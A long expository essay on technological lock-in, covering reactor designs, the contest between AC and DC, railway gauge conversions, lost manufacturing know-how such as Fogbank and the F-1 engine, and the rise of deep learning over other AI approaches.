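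China also has a 2-megawatt molten-salt reactor in the Gobi region of Gansu, described in *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒. It first sustained a chain reaction in October 2023 and reached full power in June 2024. Its operators then added thorium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction itself but turns into fissile uranium-233 when it absorbs neutrons. In November 2025 they reported that this conversion had occurred in the reactor. They plan a 10-megawatt research reactor next, and a demonstration plant of about 100 megawatts by around 2035. Corrosion is the main obstacle, because the salt circulates at 600 to 700°C and nobody yet knows whether pipes and vessels can withstand it for decades.

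This revives earlier work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a molten-salt reactor from 1965 to 1969, at times on uranium-233, and collected data on the salt's chemistry and corrosion, according to Newsbeast's *Η Κίνα άνοιξε τον δρόμο και η Τουρκία μπαίνει στο παιχνίδι*.

### Which capabilities did the world lose?

None of the main rivals belongs in the "never developed" grade, because engineers got every one of them to work.

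| Design | Early working reactor | Position in late 2026 | Grade of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy water | Canada, 1945 | About a tenth of the world's power reactors | Displaced in most countries |
| Gas-cooled, carbon dioxide | Britain, 1956 | A few ageing British plants | Displaced |
| Gas-cooled, helium | Britain, 1964 | Operating in China, permitted in the US | Displaced, and delayed as a commercial product |
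| Sodium-cooled | US, 1950s | Operating in Russia, under construction in the US | Displaced, and delayed in the US |
| Molten-salt | US, 1965 | Small experiment in China | Delayed by more than 50 years so far |
| Organic-cooled | US, 1963 | Abandoned | Displaced |

Most of these designs' capabilities have survived too. Heavy-water reactors that run on natural uranium are still sold. Experiments at the first sodium-potassium-cooled reactor in Idaho confirmed in 1953 that breeding is possible. Even light-water reactors can breed. In its last years, Shippingport ran on a thorium core that made slightly more fissile fuel than it used, an example of Bostrom's indirect route. Organic cooling seems to be the most thoroughly abandoned of the designs, but sodium and salt also offer its main benefit, a coolant that needs little pressure.

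The delays still hurt anyone who wanted high-temperature nuclear heat, because Peach Bottom's engineers could have gone on improving the technology from the 1970s. The revivals have also depended heavily on governments. The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched its molten-salt programme in 2011, and the US Department of Energy shares the cost of the TerraPower and X-energy plants. Without that support, private buyers might have waited much longer.

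It is hard to say whether lock-in has deprived people of cheap nuclear electricity as well as alternative designs. One of the rivals might have become far cheaper than light water after hundreds of plants. Nobody can rule this out, because light water has had several hundred power reactors to improve on and no rival has had nearly as many. The partial evidence from Canada, Britain and Russia gives no sign of such a large saving.

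The nearest thing to a missing capability is a commercial power station that runs on liquid fuel, which nobody has built. One possible reason is neglect, since work on the design nearly stopped for four decades. Another is corrosion, which would have been a problem whichever reactor design had become dominant. The Chinese demonstration plant should help to distinguish between these explanations if it runs long enough to show how much the salt corrodes the metal.

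## How lock-ins end: electric current and railway gauge

A lock-in, by definition, ends only with a push from outside. Governments supplied much of that push for the reactor designs now returning. Unruh, in *Understanding Carbon Lock-in*, treats industrial economies' dependence on fossil fuels as persistent rather than permanent, but that doesn't explain what ends a lock-in. Electric current and railway gauge are good cases for studying this because both involve networks, where anyone who switches alone loses the connection to everyone else.

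### Why alternating current won

Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. It supplied direct current (DC), which flows one way, at 110 volts. That was low enough for his lamps to burn steadily and for shocks to be less dangerous, but it made distance expensive. The current in a wire equals the power divided by the voltage, and the wire loses heat in proportion to the square of the current:

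loss = (power ÷ voltage)² × resistance of the wire.

Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the loss to a hundredth. At a fixed voltage, sending the same power twice as far with the same loss takes a wire with twice the length and twice the cross-section, so it needs four times the copper. Edison's system was uneconomic beyond about a mile, and a later three-wire arrangement extended the range to only a few miles.

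Alternating current (AC) reverses direction many times a second, which allows a transformer to change its voltage. A transformer is two coils of wire around an iron core. The changing current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the other, and the ratio of turns in the coils sets the ratio of the voltages. A utility could therefore raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again near the customer. A steady direct current creates no changing field, so a transformer cannot change its voltage. George Westinghouse's company was installing AC systems by 1886, and ten years later AC carried power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo, more than 20 miles away.

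Direct current had an early lead, but the transformer let AC suppliers reach customers whom Edison's DC stations could not serve at a reasonable price. DC still had better motors, batteries that could store it, and wires already under the busiest streets. Replacing this equipment would have been costly, but the rotary converter, a spinning machine that turned AC into DC, made that unnecessary. A utility could generate AC at one large station, send it across the city at high voltage, and convert it at a substation for its existing DC customers.

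Economists call a device that joins incompatible systems a gateway. *Report of a Workshop on "History & Theory of Infrastructure"* (Edwards, Jackson and colleagues, 2007) concludes that infrastructures typically form only when gateways connect dissimilar systems into networks. *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991) links one gateway, the rotary converter, to both the expansion of AC and the "eviction" of DC from American power supply between 1890 and 1910. The converter let utilities serve DC customers without DC generators, and those customers did not have to buy new motors. AC therefore took over generation and transmission while the old DC networks shrank gradually. The New York utility Con Edison disconnected its last DC customer in 2007.

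Arthur's model suggests that if popularity helped a design only through compatibility, a perfect gateway between two designs would let users of either benefit from the users of both. One design's lead would no longer matter, and everyone would go back to choosing the design they preferred. But designs also improve as their makers gain experience, and a maker of DC generators learns little from a rival's AC sales, however well the two systems connect.

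### How direct current came back

AC also has a weakness over long distances. A cable stores electric charge, and AC has to charge and discharge it every time the current reverses. In a long undersea cable, this can use up most of the capacity. DC charges the cable only once, so engineers had a reason to want high-voltage DC, but they lacked an efficient way to convert large amounts of power to it and back.

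The Swedish manufacturer ASEA spent about 25 years developing mercury-arc valves, switches that pass current in one direction through mercury vapour, to convert between AC and high-voltage DC. In 1954 it used them to connect the island of Gotland to the mainland. Silicon switches called thyristors replaced the valves from the 1970s, and high-power transistors followed in the 1990s. China now has a DC line that runs about 3,300 kilometres at 1.1 million volts and can carry 12 gigawatts, roughly the output of twelve large nuclear reactors. Most of the grid still uses AC. The converter stations at each end of a DC line are expensive, so engineers choose DC mainly for very long lines, undersea cables and links between grids that are not synchronized.

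DC is also returning inside buildings. GE's *Edison's Last Laugh* (2014) points out that virtually all computers run on DC, so a conventional data centre has to convert the AC it receives, often several times, losing some energy each time. In a technical article of May 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia set out a plan to distribute power at 800 volts DC in data centres from 2027, for racks of computers that draw a megawatt or more. At the 54 volts common inside such racks, a megawatt needs a current of about 18,500 amps, against 1,250 amps at 800 volts. The high current needed at low voltage also defeated Edison, but electronic converters can now change the voltage of DC as well. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the plan, and AC distribution remains the usual choice in data centres.

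DC took over jobs that AC did badly, at voltages Edison never used, but it did not recover the market it had lost. It had stayed in use throughout, in trams, underground railways, aluminium smelters and telephone exchanges. Manufacturers built mercury-arc equipment for some of these users decades before the Gotland link, so ASEA's engineers could start from a working technology with paying customers.

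### How a coal tramway's width spread

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. George Stephenson learned his trade on coal tramways near Newcastle that were 4 feet 8 inches wide. For the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, he used that width plus half an inch to give the wheels more room. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Engineers from abroad regarded the line as the best practice of the day and copied it. Puffert reports that over half the world's railways now use Stephenson's 4 feet 8½ inches, and he thinks most of the world might have had another gauge if the rivals had won.

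*The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890* (Puffert, 2000) traces the process line by line. A railway in a new area used whatever gauge its chief engineer knew, and later lines matched their neighbours, so a region of common gauge grew around each early line. The promoters of one Ohio railway reportedly bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order because they liked its whistle, then built their track to fit. That gauge, 4 feet 10 inches, spread over most of the state. The South's 5-foot gauge came from a line out of Charleston, whose builders chose it partly because it was a round number.

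By the 1860s eastern North America had nine gauge regions. From an average point on the network, a train could reach only 18% of the continent's track without meeting a different gauge. An anonymous writer in the *American Rail-road Journal* had predicted the costs of differing gauges in 1832 and suggested that a few large states or companies could prevent them by agreeing on a single width. But most early builders expected to serve only local traffic.

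Once grain and manufactured goods began to move by rail between the Midwest and the coast, the regions gave up their own gauges one after another.

| Region | Old gauge | Main conversion | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri, Arkansas and Texas | 5 ft 6 in | 1869 to late 1870s | New bridges and the arrival of standard-gauge lines |
| Ohio | 4 ft 10 in | 1869 to 1880 | Through traffic between the Midwest and the coast |
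| New Jersey | 4 ft 10 in | 1871 to 1874 | The Pennsylvania Railroad leased the main lines |
| Southern New York and the route to St Louis | 6 ft | 1871 to early 1880s | Competition for through traffic |
| Eastern Canada | 5 ft 6 in | 1872 to 1885 | Competition from a line that had added a third rail |
| The South | 5 ft | 1881 to 1886 | Growing trade with the rest of the country |

Conversion was cheap compared with building a railway, because most of the original expense had gone into the roadbed, which could stay as it was. Workers often only had to pull up the spikes, push one rail sideways and spike it down again. The Ohio and Mississippi Railroad, which had a 6-foot gauge, spent about $1,066 a mile to convert its track in 1871, plus $5,060 for each locomotive. Puffert gives an estimate of only $150 a mile, including equipment, for the lightly built lines of the South.

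Railways also found ways to spread the change out. The Pennsylvania Railroad eliminated a difference in gauge of an inch and a half between its lines in Ohio by moving their gauges towards each other in half-inch steps that trains could tolerate. The Erie Railroad laid a third rail along its main line in New York between 1873 and 1878, so that trains of both gauges could use it. More than 20 companies with connecting branches could then convert when it suited them, and the Erie could keep using its unconvertible locomotives until they wore out. Canada's Grand Trunk Railway tried cars with adjustable wheels from 1869, but they worked badly, and within a few years it converted its track instead.

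### Thirteen thousand miles in two days

Converting alone made little sense for most Southern railways. A line on the region's northern edge would have moved the break of gauge from one end of its track to the other, and an interior line would have cut itself off from its neighbours. So the Southern companies stopped their trains together on 31 May 1886, and over the next 36 hours work gangs moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. They adopted the Pennsylvania Railroad's gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough to standard gauge for trains to run on both.

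The economist Daniel Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, emphasises that the companies were also running a cartel, which they had formed in 1875 to end a series of price wars. Its members agreed in July 1885 to convert, and in February 1886 they set the date. Gross estimates that the change cost at least $1.2 million, or about $31 million in today's money. For one company, converting cost about 1.6 times what breaks of gauge had directly cost it each year, so it would have recovered the money in under two years.

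The cartel let the companies plan together, and its control of prices assured them that they would keep the savings. On the shorter routes in Gross's sample, the railways' share of freight rose from 40% to 56% as traffic shifted from steamships. Customers gained a more convenient service, but the cartel hardly changed its prices, and total shipments on the routes he studied did not rise measurably faster.

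Gross thinks that without collusion or mergers the conversion might not have happened at that time or on that scale. This seems right about the timing, but the cartel was probably not essential to the outcome. The Illinois Central converted its line to New Orleans in 1881 without the cartel, and the Mobile and Ohio followed in 1885. Each conversion made the next more attractive. Without the cartel, the South would probably have converted line by line, with breaks of gauge moving around the region for some years.

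All of these conversions moved railways towards Stephenson's gauge, so regions that abandoned a minority gauge left a small lock-in for a larger one. Many engineers now think a somewhat wider track would work better, but they don't expect the gain to repay the cost of changing. Puffert finds no significant part of the world where present practice has broken free of the early choices.

### Where the switch was too hard

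Breaks of gauge remain at the border between France and Spain and around most of the outer edge of the former Soviet Union. Puffert's survey counts three regional standards each in Australia and Argentina, and two gauges in extensive use in India and Chile. The publisher's description of his *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* calls such breaks expensive burdens on commerce. Converting Spain's railways to the standard gauge would have cost an estimated $5 billion. Since 1992, Spain has instead built most of its high-speed lines to that gauge and run some trains whose wheels adjust between the two gauges.

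Puffert gives Britain's small coal wagons as a strong example of lasting inefficiency. The economist Thorstein Veblen was mocking these "silly little bobtailed carriages" as early as 1915. In the mid-nineteenth century, colliery ownership of the wagons had suited both the collieries and the railways. Regulators required the railways to carry the wagons or compensate the owners, in order to protect the owners from the railways. By the early twentieth century, these rules made replacing the wagons cost the railways more than it cost society.

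The historian Van Vleck disputed that the wagons were wasteful, arguing that small loads saved customers the cost of storing coal and carting it by road. Peter Scott, who estimated large savings from modern wagons, replied that few customers benefited in this way. He also attributed much of the difference between their figures to Van Vleck's assumption that the ownership rules would stay the same. The American cartel's members owned the track and could share out the gains, while British railways needed the consent of many colliery owners who had little reason to give it. Nationalisation put the wagons and the railways under one owner.

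### Ways out of a lock-in

| Way out | Where it worked | What it needed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converter | Rotary converters, the Erie's third rail | Two working systems, and a link cheap enough for daily use | About 20 years for electricity, under 10 for the Erie |
| New component | The transformer for AC, electronic switches for DC | A job that the dominant design did badly, and a firm willing to pay for development | About 10 years for AC, about 60 for DC's return |
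| Sheltered niche | DC in trams, smelters and telephone exchanges | Customers for whom the losing design was still better | It had to last the whole 60 years |
| Coordinated switch | Southern railways, British coal wagons | Someone able to assemble the owners and divide the gains | 11 months from agreement in the South, over 30 years after Veblen's complaint in Britain |

These routes often depended on one another. The niche kept DC in use until the new component arrived, and the Erie's third rail gave the branch lines time to convert. Converters and coordinated switches address compatibility, so they would do much less for a design whose main disadvantage is that people have had too little practice at building it. Such a design needs a niche or a new component, which were the slow routes.

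The table probably makes escape look easier than it is, because the last column gives durations only for lock-ins that have ended. An average of those durations would leave out Stephenson's gauge, which has lasted nearly two centuries on public railways.

The historical record is also much more complete for designs that came back than for designs that nobody tried. Every route in the table started from something that already worked. Engineers cannot build a converter for a system that does not exist, and railways could agree on a gauge only because other lines were already using it. These cases are therefore good evidence that displaced designs can return, but weak evidence about designs that nobody developed.

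A fairer test would follow every design that engineers had proposed by some date, including those that failed. It would still miss any design that a dominant technology had discouraged people from proposing.

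## Lost know-how and the cost of reviving a technology

Direct current could return because trams, smelters and telephone exchanges had kept using it, so some people still knew how to build the equipment. Most displaced designs have no such customers. Their builders retire, the factories close, and after a few decades only documents and perhaps some old machines remain. If these are not enough to rebuild the technology, a design that once worked may be nearly as hard to build as one that nobody ever developed.

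### What documents leave out

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", which people can store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what people have not written down, and perhaps could not. They acquire it by practice or by working beside someone who has it.

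In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi use riding a bicycle as an example of know-how that is hard to put into words. Most people can do it, few can say how, and nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions. Laboratory work can be similar. Someone who knows a science only from books will fail at first if they try a delicate experiment from written instructions, and even an experienced scientist sometimes needs personal teaching or long trial and error.

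Documents can also fail for reasons unrelated to skill. A drawing may call for a part or material that no supplier makes any more, which is roughly X-energy's position with its reactor fuel. The original builders may also have left out a detail because they didn't know it was important. For example, a baker whose recipe works only with her local flour won't think to say so if she has never used any other.

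### Could people forget how to build nuclear weapons?

In a 1995 paper that is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Spinardi largely reject the common claim that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. They expect textbook physics to survive anything short of social catastrophe, but skills decay without practice and die out if no new generation learns them. If all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, a government that wanted the weapons back would in a sense have to reinvent them, because the surviving documents and hardware would not contain enough to copy. They think this might be no easier than inventing the weapons the first time.

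Part of their evidence is that the original scientists badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from extra tasks, but much of it came from practical problems the physicists had expected to be simple.

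MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at governments that tried to copy the result. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American design from a spy, and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original, and it produced a noticeably different design. These comparisons are suggestive, but it is hard to say how much of the Soviet Union's four years was due to missing skill, because the country was also rebuilding after a devastating war and had to create whole industries to supply the project.

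The rest of their evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers insisted that computer programs had not replaced human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling quickly as people retired. Designers had an obvious interest in describing themselves as irreplaceable, particularly when governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. But some of what they said was unflattering, and it showed that a group can lose part of its competence without noticing. Older staff remembered that during a voluntary three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, senior people left and those who remained came to trust their calculations more. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

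The main objection is that knowing a thing can be done makes it much easier to do again. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this. Knowing that the goal was achievable would encourage people starting over and focus their work. Some of the necessary skills might also exist in civilian industries, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that a cruder, simpler approach would work.

This objection seems especially strong for lock-in. The careful chooser in the earlier example gave up on the better design for good because a few early failures made her doubt it. A past success would have removed that doubt, though it would not have shown her how to build the design. The Soviet and British scientists had every reason to believe a bomb could be built and still found the work slow, but they succeeded. By the mid-1990s five governments had followed the United States in testing a nuclear weapon, and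 MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down.

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex. Governments would also have to dismantle its materials and institutions, and change what the weapons mean to people. On this view, forgetting how to build a technology would not alone prevent its return for long if somebody still wanted it.

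### Remaking Fogbank

The best-documented official case is Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead, which American submarines carry. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American stockpile, began a programme to extend the warhead's life and needed more Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what happened.

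The government had last made Fogbank in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, almost all the experts had retired or left, and workers had dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant. The NNSA knew this and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, to learn from the pilot plant in the meantime, and to consider developing a substitute.

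The factory, the first new manufacturing facility at its site in 30 years, started about a year late, partly because the NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. The NNSA stopped paying for work at the pilot plant after 2003 because other weapons had priority, then resumed it in 2004. It put off the substitute because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. An earlier NNSA review of a different warhead had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a wrong assumption.

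In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue" but still missed its September 2007 target for the first refurbished warhead by a year. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready while it waited. That was a little over 2% of the estimated cost of the whole W76 programme at the time. The $69 million excludes the planned cost of the new factory, so it isn't the full cost of the revival.

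The NNSA said in a 2009 statement, reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. The revival therefore took about eight years from the start of the programme, but only about one year after the NNSA made it a priority.

Commentators disagree about what went wrong. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for nuclear arms reduction, argues that GAO found bad management, not missing expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* similarly concludes that the NNSA only had to give the work some emphasis. Both groups had a stake in the answer, because they were arguing against people who used the lost skills as a reason to design new warheads. GAO's findings partly support them, because the factory's one-year delay matched the programme's delay almost exactly.

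The two explanations are more compatible than either side allows. Poor management used up the time that the NNSA had set aside for relearning the process, time the agency needed because the knowledge had been lost. Los Alamos's own account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), reports that the old process had relied on a feature its original workers did not know was essential, so even careful notes would probably have left it out.

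The substitute is just as relevant to the completion conjecture. The NNSA had considered a substitute in 2000 that would have been cheaper and easier to make, but the laboratory's computer models were not good enough to show that it would perform in the same way. By 2007 the models had improved, and Los Alamos expected to certify the substitute by the end of 2009. General progress in computing had given the government another way to achieve the same function while it struggled to recover an old skill, much as Bostrom predicts.

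The underlying problem remains. The risks described in GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020), a report on a different warhead, again include restarting dormant production. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) has devoted an issue of its magazine to capturing and preserving what its staff know.

### The Saturn V's engine

Five F-1 engines lifted each Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. According to *Blast from the Past* (2013), a Space.com article, NASA launched 65 of the engines between 1967 and 1973. It then stopped using them. Forty years later, a group of young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama set out to learn how the F-1 worked.

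NASA's engineers had documents for the F-1 rocket engine, but they wanted the hardware. In a press release in SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013), NASA asks readers to imagine an engineer who has seen the diagrams and watched the old launch films but still takes the engine apart piece by piece. The parts came from storage and from the Smithsonian Institution. One engine, number F-6049, was meant for Apollo 11, but a fault in a test kept it on the ground, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket*.

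The team refurbished the gas generator, a burner whose exhaust drives the pumps that feed the engine. NASA's *Saturn V F-1 Gas Generator Hot-fire Test* records a 20-second firing on 10 January 2013. The engineers completed 11 firings in one series and learned to handle a combination of systems and propellants that NASA had not used since before the Space Shuttle. They also collected data that NASA had not gathered in the 1960s, in a form suited to modern computer models.

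But the engineers restored only one component of the F-1, and they used surviving parts, which is much easier than making a new component. NASA wanted a starting point for a new, more affordable engine and did not intend to rebuild the F-1 as it was. It published no cost for the work in these accounts.

NASA's Space Launch System, which first flew in 2022, uses Space Shuttle engines and solid-fuel boosters instead of the F-1, the Saturn V's first-stage engine. It produces more thrust at lift-off than the Saturn V did, although the version that flew in 2022 can send less cargo to the Moon. The ability to launch very large rockets has clearly survived the loss of the F-1. Whether every useful capability of the Saturn V has survived depends on how narrowly a capability is defined.

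### Forgetting on a production line

Fogbank and the F-1 are single stories, and neither says how quickly know-how fades. Factories offer better measurements, because a firm that makes the same product repeatedly can count the hours each unit takes. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft became cheaper to build as a factory built more of them. The usual formula is

L = A × E^θ,

where L is the labour needed for the next aircraft, A is the labour for the first, E is experience, measured as the number built, and θ is a negative number. On Wright's "20 percent" curve, θ is about −0.32, so each doubling of experience cuts the labour per aircraft by a fifth.

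This formula assumes that experience lasts for ever. The economist Lanier Benkard tested that assumption in *Learning and Forgetting*, using records of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. At first the labour needed per aircraft fell as expected, and the 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Labour per aircraft then rose to a second peak at the 181st, in 1980.

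Benkard concluded that Lockheed's experience had depreciated. Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year as airlines' fortunes changed. When orders fell, it laid people off, and when orders recovered, it often could not get the same people back. A union agreement made this worse by letting senior workers move into vacant jobs, which left their own jobs to be filled. One vacancy could shift as many as ten people, all of whom needed training. Lockheed's experience with the earlier models also carried over only in part to the shorter version it introduced in 1978.

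Suppose, for illustration, that a factory builds three aircraft a month and loses 4% of its experience every month. Its experience can never exceed the equivalent of 75 aircraft, since at that level it loses three aircraft's worth a month and gains three. If the factory closes at that level for five years, it keeps about 6.5 aircraft's worth, and on Wright's curve the next aircraft would take 2.2 times as much labour as the last one built before the closure. After ten years it would have less than one aircraft's worth left and would be starting almost from the beginning.

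Other economists think forgetting matters less than this. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked on cost analysis at Lockheed's rival McDonnell Douglas, compared production before and after strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal. As Clement (2011) explains in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they then added parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft to a model of production. These factors accounted for nearly all the cost changes in McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 and reduced the apparent role of forgetting in Lockheed's L-1011. However, the economists had no record of Lockheed's parts shortages, so they used a stand-in.

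Their criticism weakens Benkard's estimate for a working factory but probably has little bearing on a closed one. During the strikes, supervisors and managers stayed and built aircraft, so the company kept people who understood the work. A factory closed for decades loses those people too. Benkard's critics also found that missing parts can raise costs as much as missing skill, which is a concern for anyone trying to revive a technology whose suppliers have gone.

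### Skills that small groups lose

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that a society can lose skills gradually even while people are still trying to pass them on. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about ten thousand years ago. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and largely stopped eating fish. By the time Europeans arrived, they had a simpler set of tools than people on the mainland.

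In Henrich's model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Copying is imperfect, and a typical learner falls short by an amount α. Learners also differ from one another, by an amount β, so a few surpass their teacher. With more learners, it is likelier that somebody will. Under Henrich's assumption about how the copying errors vary, the average change in skill from one generation to the next is

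−α + β × (0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. Skill improves if N is above e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines if N is below it. If α is seven times β, the threshold is about 620 people. If the skill is harder to copy and α is nine times β, the threshold is about 4,550.

Critics doubt that a small population explains the loss of technology in Tasmania. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied that the Tasmanians' tools suited the way they lived, and that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on the risks of their environment than on their numbers. In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and several archaeologists argued that the evidence for a link between population size and complex culture was weak. They also questioned whether people in small societies learn from the best practitioner, as the model assumes. If children learn only from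 their own parents, then in the model a bigger population gives no protection against losing skills.

Even if Henrich is wrong about Tasmania, his model suggests how a dominant design could cause know-how to be lost. The relevant N is the number of people learning a particular trade, not the world's population, and a dominant design can shrink it to a few dozen. Engineers can consult records, take apart old machines and measure their mistakes, which should make α smaller than it was for toolmakers without writing, but Fogbank shows that it doesn't fall to zero.

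### Is a revival cheaper than the first invention?

| Technology | What people still had | What happened | Compared with the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | A pilot plant and a few records | Remade by 2008, with a substitute in development | Unclear, as GAO gives no original cost |
| F-1 engine | Complete engines and diagrams | One component fired again, and other engines took over | Never fully attempted |
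| Soviet and British copies of the first bomb | A detailed description, and in Britain some of the original scientists | Both succeeded | Slower |
| Prehistoric flint tools | The tools themselves | Archaeologists learned to make them again | Unknown |

None of these is a clear case of people reviving a whole technology more cheaply than others first developed it. The Soviet and British projects copied a technology that other people still knew how to build, so they show how hard it is to work without tacit knowledge more than they show the effects of time. With flint tools, MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that nobody can be sure whether modern archaeologists have recovered the old skill or invented a new one. The difference matters to historians but doesn't affect the conjecture, because either skill produces a flint blade.

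Reviving a technology can cost more than creating it did, for reasons other than lost know-how. Late in the effort to remake Fogbank, the NNSA told its contractor to meet stricter safety requirements, and the contractor had to install earthquake-resistant equipment. The original makers may also have had suppliers and trained workers, which someone must now pay to replace. But a second attempt benefits from better instruments and the knowledge that the technology works.

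Lost know-how therefore makes it less likely in any given year that somebody will revive a technology, but it does not by itself make revival impossible. People who remember only that the technology once worked are still better placed to build it than its inventors were. The loss becomes permanent only if nobody is ever willing to pay to revive the technology, and general progress, perhaps including AI, may lower the cost.

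People seem to pay to revive a lost technology mostly when they have no substitute for it. The American government paid to remake Fogbank because it had warheads that needed the material and no approved substitute. Nobody paid to put the F-1 engine back into production, because other engines could launch a large rocket. If this pattern holds generally, it favours the conjecture, since the designs people abandon would mostly be ones they can replace.

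Two cases from one rich government are weak evidence for a general pattern, however, and both concerned goals that the government badly wanted. A capability that would help many people a little, or help them only after decades of work, may never find such a funder. A design that has never worked is even harder to fund, because its supporters can't point to a machine that once ran.

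## Why deep learning came to dominate AI

Neural networks have existed since the 1950s, but for decades most AI researchers preferred other approaches, and neural networks had trouble attracting funding. Now almost every leading AI system is a neural network, and the other approaches are short of money and attention. Neural networks may have won on merit, or because an advantage in hardware, software and skills kept growing. If the second explanation is right, nobody knows how good the alternatives could have become.

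### What deep learning replaced

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. A neural network turns its input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers and passes the list through its layers in turn. Each layer multiplies the list by a large table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and applies a simple rule to the result. During training, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the network's errors, and the computer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. Nearly all the computing consists of multiplying tables of numbers, or matrices.

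Deep learning overtook three main approaches. In symbolic AI, people write facts and rules, and a program draws conclusions from them. Probabilistic models estimate from data how likely each outcome is. An n-gram model, for example, predicts the next word by counting which words followed the previous few in a large collection of text. Kernel methods measure how similar a new case is to each training example and combine the known answers, giving more weight to the more similar ones.

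*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes how AI research narrowed twice. Around 2015, deep learning pushed kernel methods and other general-purpose techniques to the margins of research on images and language. The field then converged on the transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers had introduced for translation in 2017. A mechanism called attention lets a transformer draw on the other words in a text when it processes each word.

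### The case for merit

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods that take advantage of more computing power eventually win "by a large margin". Computing keeps getting cheaper, but a researcher on a short project has a roughly fixed amount of it, so the easiest way to improve a system is to build in human knowledge. This helps at first but tends to complicate the system, which makes it harder to use extra computing power later.

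Suppose a hand-built system scores 60 points and gains 2 with each doubling of computing power, while a general one scores 40 and gains 6. The general system catches up after five doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, that takes ten years, which is longer than most research projects.

Design B in Arthur's second example also started slowly, but it could improve only if people bought it. In Sutton's account, the slow starter improves because computers get cheaper, whether or not anybody is working on it, so an early lead is much less likely to be permanent.

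Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later improved on the statistical methods. In computer vision, researchers discarded their hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes. The turning point was a 2012 contest in recognising photographs, where a neural network from the University of Toronto left the right label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

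Machine translation is a closer test, because the older approach also had scale and money. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) recount how Google presented an n-gram system in 2005 that was trained on well over a trillion words with more than a thousand processor cores. Researchers spent the next decade trying to improve such systems with grammar and meaning. Google tested the promising ideas at full scale, but its statistical translator remained a table of phrases to the end. Neural systems then won the field's annual contests within two years, and Google switched to them in 2016. The n-gram approach had a decade of investment and mature software behind it, so a theory of strong lock-in would not predict that it would be replaced so quickly.

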